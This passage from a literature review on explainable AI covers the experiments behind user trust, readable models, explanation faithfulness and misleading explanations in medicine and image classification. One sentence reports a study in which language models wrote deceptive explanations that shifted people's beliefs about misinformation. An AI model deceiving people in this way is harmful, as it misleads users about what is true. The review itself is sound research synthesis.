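Dermatologists may also have improved by deferring to the network more. In the cases Chanda and colleagues used to analyse eye movements, dermatologists agreed with the network 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them. The network scored 86.5% on its main set of test images, better than the average dermatologist in either round, so agreeing with it more often would by itself tend to raise their accuracy.

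Among the 61 dermatologists in that analysis, years of experience were not significantly correlated with how much they gained (correlation −0.08, p = 0.55). With so small a sample, the data are compatible with anything from modestly larger gains for less experienced dermatologists to slightly larger gains for more experienced ones. A score based on 16 photographs also measures one person's improvement only crudely, which makes a real link harder to detect.

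The same group's 2024 study found that more experienced dermatologists gained more from explanations, although the average gain in accuracy was not significant. Chanda and colleagues think the results may differ because the 2024 study asked how regularly dermatologists used dermoscopy, the technique that produces these magnified images, while the 2025 study counted years in the profession, which can be high even for someone who rarely uses the technique.

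Another possible reason, which neither study tested, is that the 2024 system showed every explanation it generated, including low-confidence ones, while the 2025 system showed only the one with the highest confidence. Dermatologists who know the technique well may be better at ignoring weak explanations, a skill that matters less when the system has already removed them.

### Beginners like explanations more

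Less experienced users also tend to rate explanations more highly. In *Painting the Black Box White*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) asked 25 cardiology residents, who were in training, and 19 specialists to diagnose 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis and was right 70% of the time. The participants then saw a short written explanation, for example that one of the normal waves was missing and the rhythm was irregular, and could revise their answer. They believed the AI had produced the explanations, but a cardiologist had written them and had made 40% wrong or not fully relevant.

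Residents rated the explanations higher than specialists did. The effect size means that, leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen resident would have given a higher average rating than a randomly chosen specialist about three times out of four. The residents' trust in AI support also rose significantly during the experiment, while the specialists' did not. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have pointed residents to features of the ECG that they could not interpret alone but that specialists already knew.

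Participants as a whole rated wrong explanations about as highly as correct ones. This counts against the idea that experts benefit because they can check explanations, since 19 of the 44 participants were specialists. But Cabitza and colleagues did not report separately how residents and specialists rated the wrong explanations, so the specialists may have recognised them while the residents did not, or both groups may have missed them. The researchers also recorded each participant's diagnosis before and after the explanation. These data could show which group the wrong explanations misled more, but the published analysis does not break the changes down by expertise.

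Hospital staff describe a similar difference in what they need. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study of clinicians, a senior nurse says of junior colleagues who are still learning that "they're the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people." However, only two participants raised the subject of experience. Junior nurses who need an explanation are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

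### Which account fits the evidence better

The evidence that experts have less to learn from explanations is a little stronger. Three findings are consistent with this idea. Gaube and colleagues' radiologists were highly accurate without arrows, and Cabitza and colleagues' specialists gave lower ratings. Palod and colleagues found that people who already knew the solution to a science problem did best without an explanation, although that group made few judgements.

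Wang and Yin's comparison and the 2024 dermatology study support the idea that experts check explanations. The studies in which beginners followed wrong advice more often also seem to support it, but experts may resist wrong advice simply because they are surer of their own answers. For example, a qualified radiographer who has already decided that a wrist is broken can ignore the heatmap and reject wrong advice using only their knowledge of wrists.

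In experiments by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists followed more of the AI's wrong outputs with heatmaps than without them, while factory workers followed fewer. The factory workers had a picture of a faultless product for comparison, so being able to check the AI's output may have mattered more than expertise.

To tell these possibilities apart, an experiment would have to give experts and beginners the same cases, use an AI that is sometimes wrong, and compare the AI's answer alone with the same answer plus an explanation. It would also need to report how often each group followed right and wrong answers. Gaube, Chanda, Cabitza, Rainey and their colleagues all gave the same cases to people with different amounts of experience, but none of their studies reports this full comparison. Pooling older studies does not provide it either, because most of the experiments in Haag's meta-analysis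 recruited only lay people.

### Knowledge of AI

Even fewer studies compare people who know a lot about AI with people who don't. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, tested ten machine learning experts and ten novices on DashAI, a program that lets people train and examine models without writing code. Participants generated and interpreted three kinds of explanation for models that classify rows of data:

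- Permutation feature importance shuffles the values of one feature, such as income, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.
- A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature rises or falls.
- KernelSHAP estimates the SHAP scores for a single case.

In Abarca and colleagues' study, at least 80% of the participants completed each task, and KernelSHAP had the lowest completion rate. Novices rated the explanations more highly overall, especially for usefulness, accuracy and trust, while experts more often complained that they lacked detail or were incomplete. With only 20 participants, the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.082). The researchers also classified each person's average rating as above or below the middle before comparing the groups, which discards information and makes a real difference harder to detect.

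If the difference is real, the experts' lower ratings may be better informed. Someone who knows how SHAP works also knows how easily its scores are misread, which a novice can't tell from a tidy chart. But nobody in this experiment used an explanation to make a decision, and no group worked without explanations, so the ratings don't show who would have used the explanations better.

In Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment, physicians who rated their own knowledge of AI one point higher on a five-point scale had about 1.3 times the odds of a correct diagnosis, after the analysis accounted for whether they were radiologists. That would raise accuracy from 85% to about 88%. All the advice was correct, so these physicians may just have been more willing to accept it. Gaube and colleagues also did not test whether these physicians gained more from the arrows.

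### What different users want to know

People who build AI systems and people who use them also differ in what they want an explanation to contain. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance measures. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it in their normal work, and they learned about the systems partly by trying them out. An explanation that satisfies a system's developer may therefore not tell clinicians what they want to know.

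Patients may want different explanations from doctors. In *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients considered clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that described causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, possibly because a statement such as "with lower blood pressure, the AI would have rated your risk as low" seems to tell a patient what to change. But the statement describes only what would change the AI's output, and the patient's real risk might not fall with it. A patient would need some medical knowledge to notice the difference.

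## Are simpler models easier to understand and use?

Simple models are easier to understand in the sense that people who can see a short formula are better at predicting its output. But experiments have not shown that this leads to better decisions, and in some of them, people who saw the formula corrected less of the model's largest mistakes. People who saw explanations from image classifiers designed to be interpretable still believed more than half of the classifiers' wrong answers.

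### Readable models and explained models

A person can read some models directly. A short linear formula multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether a loan applicant has missed a payment, and each answer leads to another question or to a decision. A rule list is a sequence of "if" statements in which the first one that applies gives the answer.

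The alternative is to train a complex model and then explain its outputs with a method such as LIME or SHAP, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. Unlike a formula on the screen, which is the model itself, a post-hoc explanation describes a model that the user still cannot read, so it may leave out or misstate part of what the model does.

Additive models are more flexible than linear formulas but still readable. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) gives their general form:

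prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

Each input x has its own function f, which can be a curve instead of a straight line. In a model of health risk, for example, the curve for age might stay flat until 50 and then climb. Because each function uses only one input, a reader can see the whole model by looking at the curves one by one. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) points out that an additive model whose curves rise and fall in steps can be converted into a decision tree. Users can therefore be shown the same model as curves or as a tree, and one may be much easier to read than the other.

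### Apartment prices with the formula shown or hidden

The most thorough test of readable models comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four preregistered experiments, about 3,800 American crowd workers estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Most of them had help from a linear model, whose simpler version used two inputs:

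price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment of 925 square feet with one bathroom, this gives $1,015,000. The other version kept these three numbers and added weights for six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The two versions were about equally accurate, and they gave the same price, to the nearest $100,000, for nearly every apartment in the experiments. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Differences in people's behaviour therefore came from how the model was presented rather than from its accuracy.

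In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at forward simulation, and those who saw the eight-input formula were the worst, worse even than those who saw no formula. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen the two-input formula on earlier apartments also gave estimates closer to the model's prediction before they saw that prediction. They had probably learned how much a bathroom added to the model's predicted price.

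Understanding the simple model did not make people follow it more. On ordinary apartments, people who could see its formula gave estimates about as far from the model's predictions as people who had the eight-input model with its formula hidden. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants. The third experiment measured the model's influence more directly, by asking for an estimate before and after people saw the prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved halfway to the prediction. Again, people did not move significantly further with the simple visible model than with the complex hidden one.

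To see whether people would catch a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-input model prices it at $1,516,000, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom and ignores the number of bedrooms. People who saw a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than those who did not. The table shows how the result changed across the experiments.

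| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of showing the formula on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | People corrected the price less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | People corrected the price less |
| 3 | 999 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | People corrected the price less |
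| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual number of rooms | No significant difference |

### Why a visible formula might hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. Someone concentrating on the model's weights and sums may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. In the third experiment, people had already looked at each apartment without the model, which gave them a better chance to spot the unusual ones.

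In the first two experiments, the harm may have had a second cause. People gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen, and this number may have pulled the estimate towards it. People who knew the formula correctly guessed the inflated price, while those who didn't tended to guess lower because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and the harm remained, so the guesses cannot fully explain it.

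The warning in the fourth experiment fits the overload account but does not prove it. The message told people that the apartment was unusual and asked them to consider this, which would help anyone who had missed the problem for any reason. The formula in that experiment had only two inputs, so "distraction" may be a better word than "overload". Overload seems more likely with the eight-input formula. In the first two experiments, the people who saw it made the largest errors on ordinary apartments, though the researchers had not predicted this.

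These findings cover only lay people and one kind of model. Participants could also see six facts that the two-input model did not use, and may have thought it too crude to deserve more trust.

### Rules, tables and curves

A readable model can be simple in several ways, some of which matter more than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested decision sets, which are collections of "if" rules that a reader can scan in any order. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. With the rules in front of them, participants worked out what the system would recommend, checked a given recommendation, or judged whether a change in the alien's situation would change the recommendation.

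New concepts slowed people down the most. For example, a decision set might define "unsettled" as "coughing or sleepy" in one line and then use the word in later rules. Each extra concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, compared with one second for each extra line and about two for each extra item in a rule's outcome. Repeating the same condition in several rules made no significant difference.

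Naming the concepts did not help either. People answered roughly 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out "coughing or sleepy" every time than when they had to look up what "unsettled" meant. Shortening a model by naming its intermediate steps may therefore make it slower to use, although names that users already know might not slow them down as much.

None of these changes had a significant effect on errors. But Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and excluded those who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people recruited. People who are less careful or have less time might make more mistakes with complex rules instead of taking longer. Participants were also less accurate when they had to judge the effect of a change than when they worked out a recommendation.

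The layout of the rules can matter too. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared three ways of presenting a model. A decision table lists combinations of conditions, such as high income and no missed payments, with the outcome for each. In a credit-scoring task, people preferred the tables and answered more accurately with them than with trees or rules. But Lage and colleagues also cite a 1992 study in which people preferred trees to tables for games, so tables may not be best for every task.

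Recent studies of additive models mostly test whether people can read the curves. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces a model in which an input can have different curves under different conditions. After instructions on how to read the plots, 25 people, from novices to machine learning experts, answered 83.2% of five warm-up questions correctly. They had to say how much an input contributed to a prediction or how changing an input would alter it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could do similar tasks with a short formula. Success on these questions does not show that the curves would improve people's decisions.

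*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) treats readability as depending on the person as well as the model. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, so it is possible to choose one that suits the reader. Participants played managers of a bike-sharing company and rated several additive models. One group then received a model matched to its ratings, while the other received a random one. Everyone had to draw five business insights from the model they received.

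### How users rank the models

Developers commonly assume that more accurate models are harder to explain. In the usual ranking, linear regression is the easiest to explain, followed by decision trees, support vector machines, ensembles (which combine many models) and neural networks. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Facilities* (Herm, 2023) reports an experiment that compared this ranking with the opinions of 201 medical students.

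Half of the students considered models that predicted heart disease from 13 facts about a patient, and the other half considered models that detected tumours in brain scans. They saw how each type of model presented a prediction, without a post-hoc explanation, and rated how self-explanatory the model was from 1 to 7. The table gives the median ratings and the models' accuracy.

| Model, from easiest to hardest in the usual ranking | Rating, heart disease | Rating, brain scans | Accuracy, heart disease | Accuracy, brain scans |
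|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 | 3 | 63.4% | 44.5% |
| Decision tree | 6 | 4 | 73.9% | 58.0% |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 3 | 82.3% | 65.7% |
| Random forest (an ensemble of trees) | 5 | 4 | 77.5% | 66.0% |
| Neural network | 2 | 2 | 84.4% | 89.5% |

The ratings fall into three groups rather than declining steadily. Students rated the two tree-based models highest, linear regression and the support vector machine in the middle, and the neural network lowest. Linear regression is a weighted sum, which looks simple to a statistician, but the medical students apparently found it less clear than the tree-based models.

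The random forest's high rating is less convincing because the students saw only some of its 100 trees, and nobody could read the whole model. The neural network's low rating was almost guaranteed, since it had no explanation of its own to show. When another 98 students saw the brain-scan network with the important area of the image highlighted, the median rating was 6 rather than 2, higher than the first group's rating for the decision tree on the same kind of scan.

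These ratings only measure opinions. Herm also describes a study in which 165 people rated several models and then answered questions that tested whether they understood the results and could apply them. Higher ratings tended to go with better answers, but not always. People did comparatively well with a neural network that had a post-hoc explanation, so a readable model is not always the one people understand best.

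### Image models that are interpretable by design

For photographs, a short formula over the pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Researchers have instead built neural networks that reach their answers through steps a person is supposed to be able to follow. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested three of them on photographs of birds:

- BagNet scores small areas of the photograph separately for each species, adds up the scores and picks the species with the highest total.
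- ProtoPNet compares parts of the photograph with typical patches from its training images, called prototypes, and adds up the weighted similarities.
- ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether the photograph contains one.

Kim and colleagues also tested an ordinary neural network with Grad-CAM heatmaps for comparison. Each test had 50 crowd workers, who did not see the names of the species and so had to rely on the explanations. In one task, workers saw a single prediction and said whether it was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the correct species. The last column of the table covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

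| Model | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Correct choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

BagNet and ProtoPNet helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones somewhat better than Grad-CAM did. The gap between the first two columns was 18 to 20 percentage points for these models and 5 for Grad-CAM. But people still believed most of the wrong predictions, and when they had to choose among four species, they did better with Grad-CAM than with any of the three interpretable models. With ProtoTree, their score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

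People using ProtoTree struggled to judge whether a prototype appeared in the photograph, which was the question at each step of the tree. The tree structure was not the problem, since participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, and Kim and colleagues had cut ProtoTree's path of up to ten steps down to the last two. Participants' ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no relation to the model's similarity scores (correlation 0.06). A neural network calculates those scores, so the readable steps of the tree depend on a calculation that people cannot read.

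BagNet's rule is even simpler: it chooses the species whose heatmap has the highest total. Yet people correctly identified its choice only 50.4% of the time on photographs it had classified correctly and 30.0% on those it had misclassified. The four heatmaps looked too similar for people to compare the totals by eye.

The experiment had no group that judged the predictions without explanations, because with the names hidden, participants would have had no basis for judging them. We therefore cannot tell how much of the misplaced belief came from the explanations and how much from a general tendency to trust the model. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for hiding the similarity scores and not showing the prototypes the way the models use them. A more complete display might have helped, but the full ProtoTree overwhelmed people in Kim and colleagues'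 pilot studies.

Concept models have a similar problem. They first predict named features, such as wing colour, and then use these to choose a species. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the concepts these models learn may not correspond to the real-world features they are named after. When a user reads "red wing" and agrees, the model may not have measured wing colour.

### What the designer gives up

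How much accuracy a simpler model loses depends on the data. In the apartment experiments, a formula with two inputs was about as accurate as one with eight. On the heart disease data, Herm found a gap of more than ten percentage points between the decision tree and the neural network. The gap was not statistically significant, but the data covered only 303 patients, and a difference that large would matter to a hospital if it were real. On the brain scans, the tree was 31 percentage points less accurate than the network. Linear regression was less accurate there than always answering "no tumour", which would have been right about 55% of the time.

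People say they would give up some accuracy to get explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they chose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk use such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for a high-risk one such as driving. Those participants had just shown that they could not reliably use the explanations to spot errors, so this would probably have been a bad trade for them.

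A readable model has advantages that don't show up in a user's individual decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could invent an apartment that their model would get wrong because they could see in its formula how much it added for each bathroom. With a black box, they would have needed many tests to find the same weakness. A regulator can check a readable formula for forbidden inputs such as race, and a worker without a computer can apply a short one by hand.

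Designers can keep these advantages without showing users the formula for every case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding it until someone asks, though they did not test whether this would prevent the harm they found.

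## Does an explanation have to be faithful to the model to be useful?

An explanation has to match the model fairly closely for people to learn how the model behaves. But among the explanation methods developers use, those with higher faithfulness scores have not reliably helped people more. An explanation can also help with a task by giving people true information about the subject, even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

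### How software scores faithfulness

Usually nobody knows exactly what drove a neural network's output, so developers can't compare an explanation with the truth. Instead, they often remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see how the output changes.

In a deletion test, software blacks out a photograph's pixels in order of their heatmap scores, highest first, and records the network's confidence in its label after each step. Suppose the network starts out 90% confident that a photograph shows a dog. If its confidence has dropped to 20% by the time a tenth of the picture is black, the heatmap gave high scores to pixels that affect the network's output. If its confidence is still 85%, the heatmap ranked those pixels too low. An insertion test starts with a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so confidence should rise quickly if the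 heatmap is faithful.

A photograph with black patches looks unlike the training images, and the network's confidence may fall for that reason alone. Some researchers therefore retrain the network after each removal. The score also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Colin and colleagues point out that an explanation method that works by blacking out patches has an advantage in a test that does the same.

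Another approach measures how much the explanation overlaps with a known cause. For photographs, researchers often calculate how much of the heatmap falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. But *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that a network may use different features than people do. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a heatmap that highlights the water is faithful but gets a low score.

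To avoid this problem, researchers can plant the cause of a model's output themselves. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers labelled reviews "positive" or "negative" at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Only these words could reveal the label, so a model trained on the reviews must have used them to be right more than 97% of the time. A faithful explanation would give them nearly all of the weight. Attention scores are weights inside some language-processing models, and people sometimes read them as explanations. In this experiment, they gave the planted words 8.6% of the weight, barely more than the words' 7.9% share of the text.

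Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some heatmap methods produced maps that did not depend on the model. They compare these methods to software that traces the edges in a picture without using a model. The heatmaps can look convincing because they follow the outline of the object.

Developers use faithfulness scores because they can calculate them for thousands of images without recruiting participants. They also assume that explanations with higher scores are more useful, because an explanation that misrepresents the model will mislead people. This is plausible, but until recently nobody had tested it by changing only an explanation's faithfulness and measuring what people learned.

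### A controlled test

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026) ran this test with 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants saw wavy lines, like share price charts, and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. Each line had 200 points and wandered at random, except for an added peak or valley 30 points long at a random position. A peak meant class A and a valley meant class B. The random parts of the line also rose and fell, so the added feature was hard to spot by eye.

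The researchers used a rule they had written themselves instead of a real AI, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation should highlight. A heatmap over the line marked the area that had supposedly decided the class, but did not show whether it contained a peak or a valley. The heatmaps looked equally neat in every group, but only one group saw the right area marked. For the others, the researchers moved the marked area sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the added feature.

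Participants first made 20 practice predictions and learned the AI's answer after each. They then predicted its answers for 20 new lines, with heatmaps but without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Share of the marked area that was correct | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
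| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

People's predictions were about 15 percentage points less accurate when explanations were 70% correct than when they were fully correct, and 17 percentage points less accurate when explanations were 55% correct. Both differences were statistically significant. At 70% correctness, the marked area had moved by only nine of the line's 200 points, which was enough to bring people's predictions close to guessing.

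The average was about 6.6 points lower at 85% faithfulness than at 100%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Developers therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a small loss of faithfulness matters.

Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which explanations are no longer useful and further errors make little difference. They could rule out a drop in performance of ten points or more between 70% and 55%. However, people whose explanations were 70% correct scored only 4.4 points above guessing, so a ten-point drop would have required them to do worse than chance. Performance also fell by similar amounts from 100% to 85% correctness (6.6 points) and from 85% to 70% (8.1 points). A steady decline that stops at the level of guessing would produce much the same averages as a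 threshold.

### Who learned the rule

The averages combine people who learned to predict the AI with people who did not. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, while many of the others stayed near chance. With explanations that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the explanation therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI well, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

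It is unclear why so many people failed with perfect explanations. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. Some may not have done so. When asked what pattern the AI used, six people in this group described only the coloured area, not the line underneath.

People who predicted well did not always know the rule. Of the 23 who did well with fully correct explanations, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the line, and two named none. Baer and colleagues suggest that some had learned to connect a shape with a class but could not put this into words. Others may have learned how to use the heatmap without forming an accurate idea of the AI's rule. The study can't separate these possibilities because it relied on one open question about an abstract pattern.

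Every group in the experiment saw a heatmap, so the results also cannot show whether a 70% correct explanation is useless or worse than no explanation, for instance because it draws attention to the wrong place. The experiment's correctness percentages also do not translate into deletion or insertion scores, so a developer whose method gets a good deletion score does not know where it would fall on Baer and colleagues' scale.

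### Do the scores predict which heatmaps help?

Other studies have compared real heatmap methods and mostly found that those with better automatic scores do not help people more. Colin and colleagues found no link between scores and usefulness in their experiments with wolves, leaves and foxes, and Nguyen and colleagues found that scores correlated poorly with how well people judged labels using heatmaps.

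Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three saliency-map methods on 166 graduates in information or communication technology. The model was ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. For each of 12 categories, such as ostriches, participants saw three photographs with their heatmaps. They then estimated what percentage of photographs in that category the network labelled correctly, and predicted whether it would label each of six more correctly.

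One group saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, another saw LIME, and the third saw Guided Backpropagation, which traces influences back through the network and produces something like a sketch of the object's edges. The table shows how well each group did, followed by three of the seven automatic scores.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating the network's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
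| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the heatmap that falls on the object | 39% | 44% | 41% |

People estimated the network's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either of the other methods, though only by two or three points. But Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven automatic scores. Even scores that are supposed to measure the same thing ranked the methods differently, with Guided Backpropagation first on deletion and last on insertion.

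Kares and colleagues also checked whether people did better on categories whose heatmaps had better scores, and the results were contradictory. With LIME, for example, people's estimates were closer to the truth when the deletion score was better, but further from it when the insertion score was better. This part of the study is weak evidence either way, because it relies on 12 categories that also differed in other ways and involved 21 separate tests.

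Heatmap methods differ in more than faithfulness, which makes all of these comparisons hard to interpret. Grad-CAM draws a few smooth patches, while Guided Backpropagation draws fine lines, and people may find one easier to read regardless of which is more faithful. Colin and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and ease of reading. A list of all of a network's settings, for example, would be completely faithful, but nobody could use it. In their experiments, how complicated a heatmap looked was a better guide to whether it would fail than how faithful it was.

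A correlation can also be weak because people did not need the heatmap. Baer and colleagues note that Nguyen and colleagues' participants often succeeded with heatmaps that missed the object, presumably because they could recognise the object themselves. The methods in such studies may also have scored too similarly to make a noticeable difference to people.

In Colin and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM heatmaps helped people predict the wolf classifier's labels and decoy heatmaps did not. This suggests that faithfulness matters to some degree, because a heatmap needed some connection to the model to help. Among heatmaps that have such a connection, the standard scores do not show which will help most.

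### Explanations that are plainly wrong

Other experiments tested how explanations with obvious errors affect people's decisions. In an early example, *Can You Explain That?* (2019), players tried to identify a secret picture by asking an AI questions about it. Incorrect explanations made players do worse than no explanations, apparently because players stopped believing the AI's correct answers. Correct explanations did not improve performance overall, but a few correct ones helped when most of the AI's answers were wrong.

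In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. The AI identified half of the birds correctly. Some participants saw a short text listing the bird's features, and others saw three photographs that the software had selected as similar. A test beforehand divided the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts.

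Each participant saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect explanations. An explanation was correct if it fitted the species the AI had named. A text was incorrect if, for example, it wrongly described that species as having a grey head, and a set of photographs was incorrect if at least two showed other species.

Non-experts were less accurate with incorrect explanations. They scored 42.9% with incorrect texts and 48.8% with correct ones. The gap was larger with photographs, where they scored 36.7% with incorrect ones and 49.3% with correct ones. Experts scored higher than the AI's 50% even when the explanations were incorrect.

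When the AI was right and a non-expert's first answer was wrong, incorrect photographs made the non-expert 26 percentage points less likely to switch to the right answer. This is probably because seeing three pictures of different birds made people less confident in the AI's answer.

When the AI was wrong, however, incorrect photographs helped experts keep correct answers. Experts who had first identified the bird correctly kept their answer 57% of the time when the photographs did not match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time when they did. Seeing three photographs of the species the AI had wrongly named apparently persuaded many experts to abandon a correct answer.

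Language models can write persuasive explanations for false claims. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

### What people remember after a wrong explanation

People may also learn something false from an explanation and still believe it once the AI is gone. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this with 160 people who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, supplied the answers and explanations. The answers were always right, but for one group the researchers had it write explanations describing features of the other styles.

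Each participant classified six buildings alone, 12 with whatever support their group received, and then six more alone. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The scores in the "before" column are calculated from the published gains.

| Group | Before | With support | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer alone | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
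| Answer and incorrect explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While they had the AI's help, people shown incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people shown correct ones (p = 0.021), but not significantly worse than people shown only the answer. Since the AI was always right, the lost accuracy came from people rejecting its answers.

The paper's data do not establish the abstract's claim that incorrect explanations also impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards. The nine-point gap on the last test between the two groups with explanations was not significant (p = 0.085), and almost seven points of it existed before anyone saw the AI. From the first test to the last, people with correct explanations improved by 13.7 points and people with incorrect ones by 11.2. Both groups seem to have learned something simply from seeing the right answers for 12 buildings.

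There is better evidence that the incorrect explanations affected what people thought they had learned. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, significantly lower than the 62.4% scored by people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046), but not significantly different from the 60.0% scored by people who had seen correct explanations. As with some of Baer and colleagues' participants, answering correctly did not guarantee that people could give the right reason.

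### Matching the model and matching the world

The experiments on birds and buildings tested whether explanations were true of the species or style that the AI had named, which is not faithfulness in the strict sense. GPT-4o's correct explanations described real features of the buildings, but those features may not have led the model to its answer. People could learn from a correct explanation whether or not it was faithful.

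An "incorrect" explanation can also be faithful to the model. Morrison and colleagues' software chose its photographs by comparing features that a network had extracted from the images. When it chose photographs of three different species, people saw an "incorrect" explanation, but the photographs may have accurately reflected which birds the network represented with similar features.

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the AI always followed the true rule, so an explanation that was right about the AI was also right about the lines. Real models make mistakes and learn misleading patterns, so an explanation can be, as Baer and colleagues put it, "right about the model and wrong about the task." They propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, to test whether people notice a flawed rule when an explanation describes it accurately.

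For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, a heatmap that highlights the snow is faithful and gives an engineer a reason to reject the model. But someone using the same heatmap to learn what wolves look like would learn something false. A heatmap that highlighted the animal's ears and muzzle would be better for that person, but it would hide the fault from the engineer. It would also score higher on a test that measures how much the heatmap overlaps with a box drawn around the animal.

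## What makes an explanation easy to understand?

An explanation is easiest to understand when it directly answers the user's question. Extra detail can make it harder to follow, and in one experiment doctors made worse diagnoses when they saw more detail. No format is best for every purpose. People can also feel that they understand an explanation they have misread.

Measured understanding is how well people do on a test, such as forward simulation or a question about what the explanation means. Felt understanding is how well people say they understand, usually on a five-point scale. Many studies of explanation format measure only felt understanding. Others measure only how accurate people's decisions are, which can improve without any understanding.

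### Matching the form to the question

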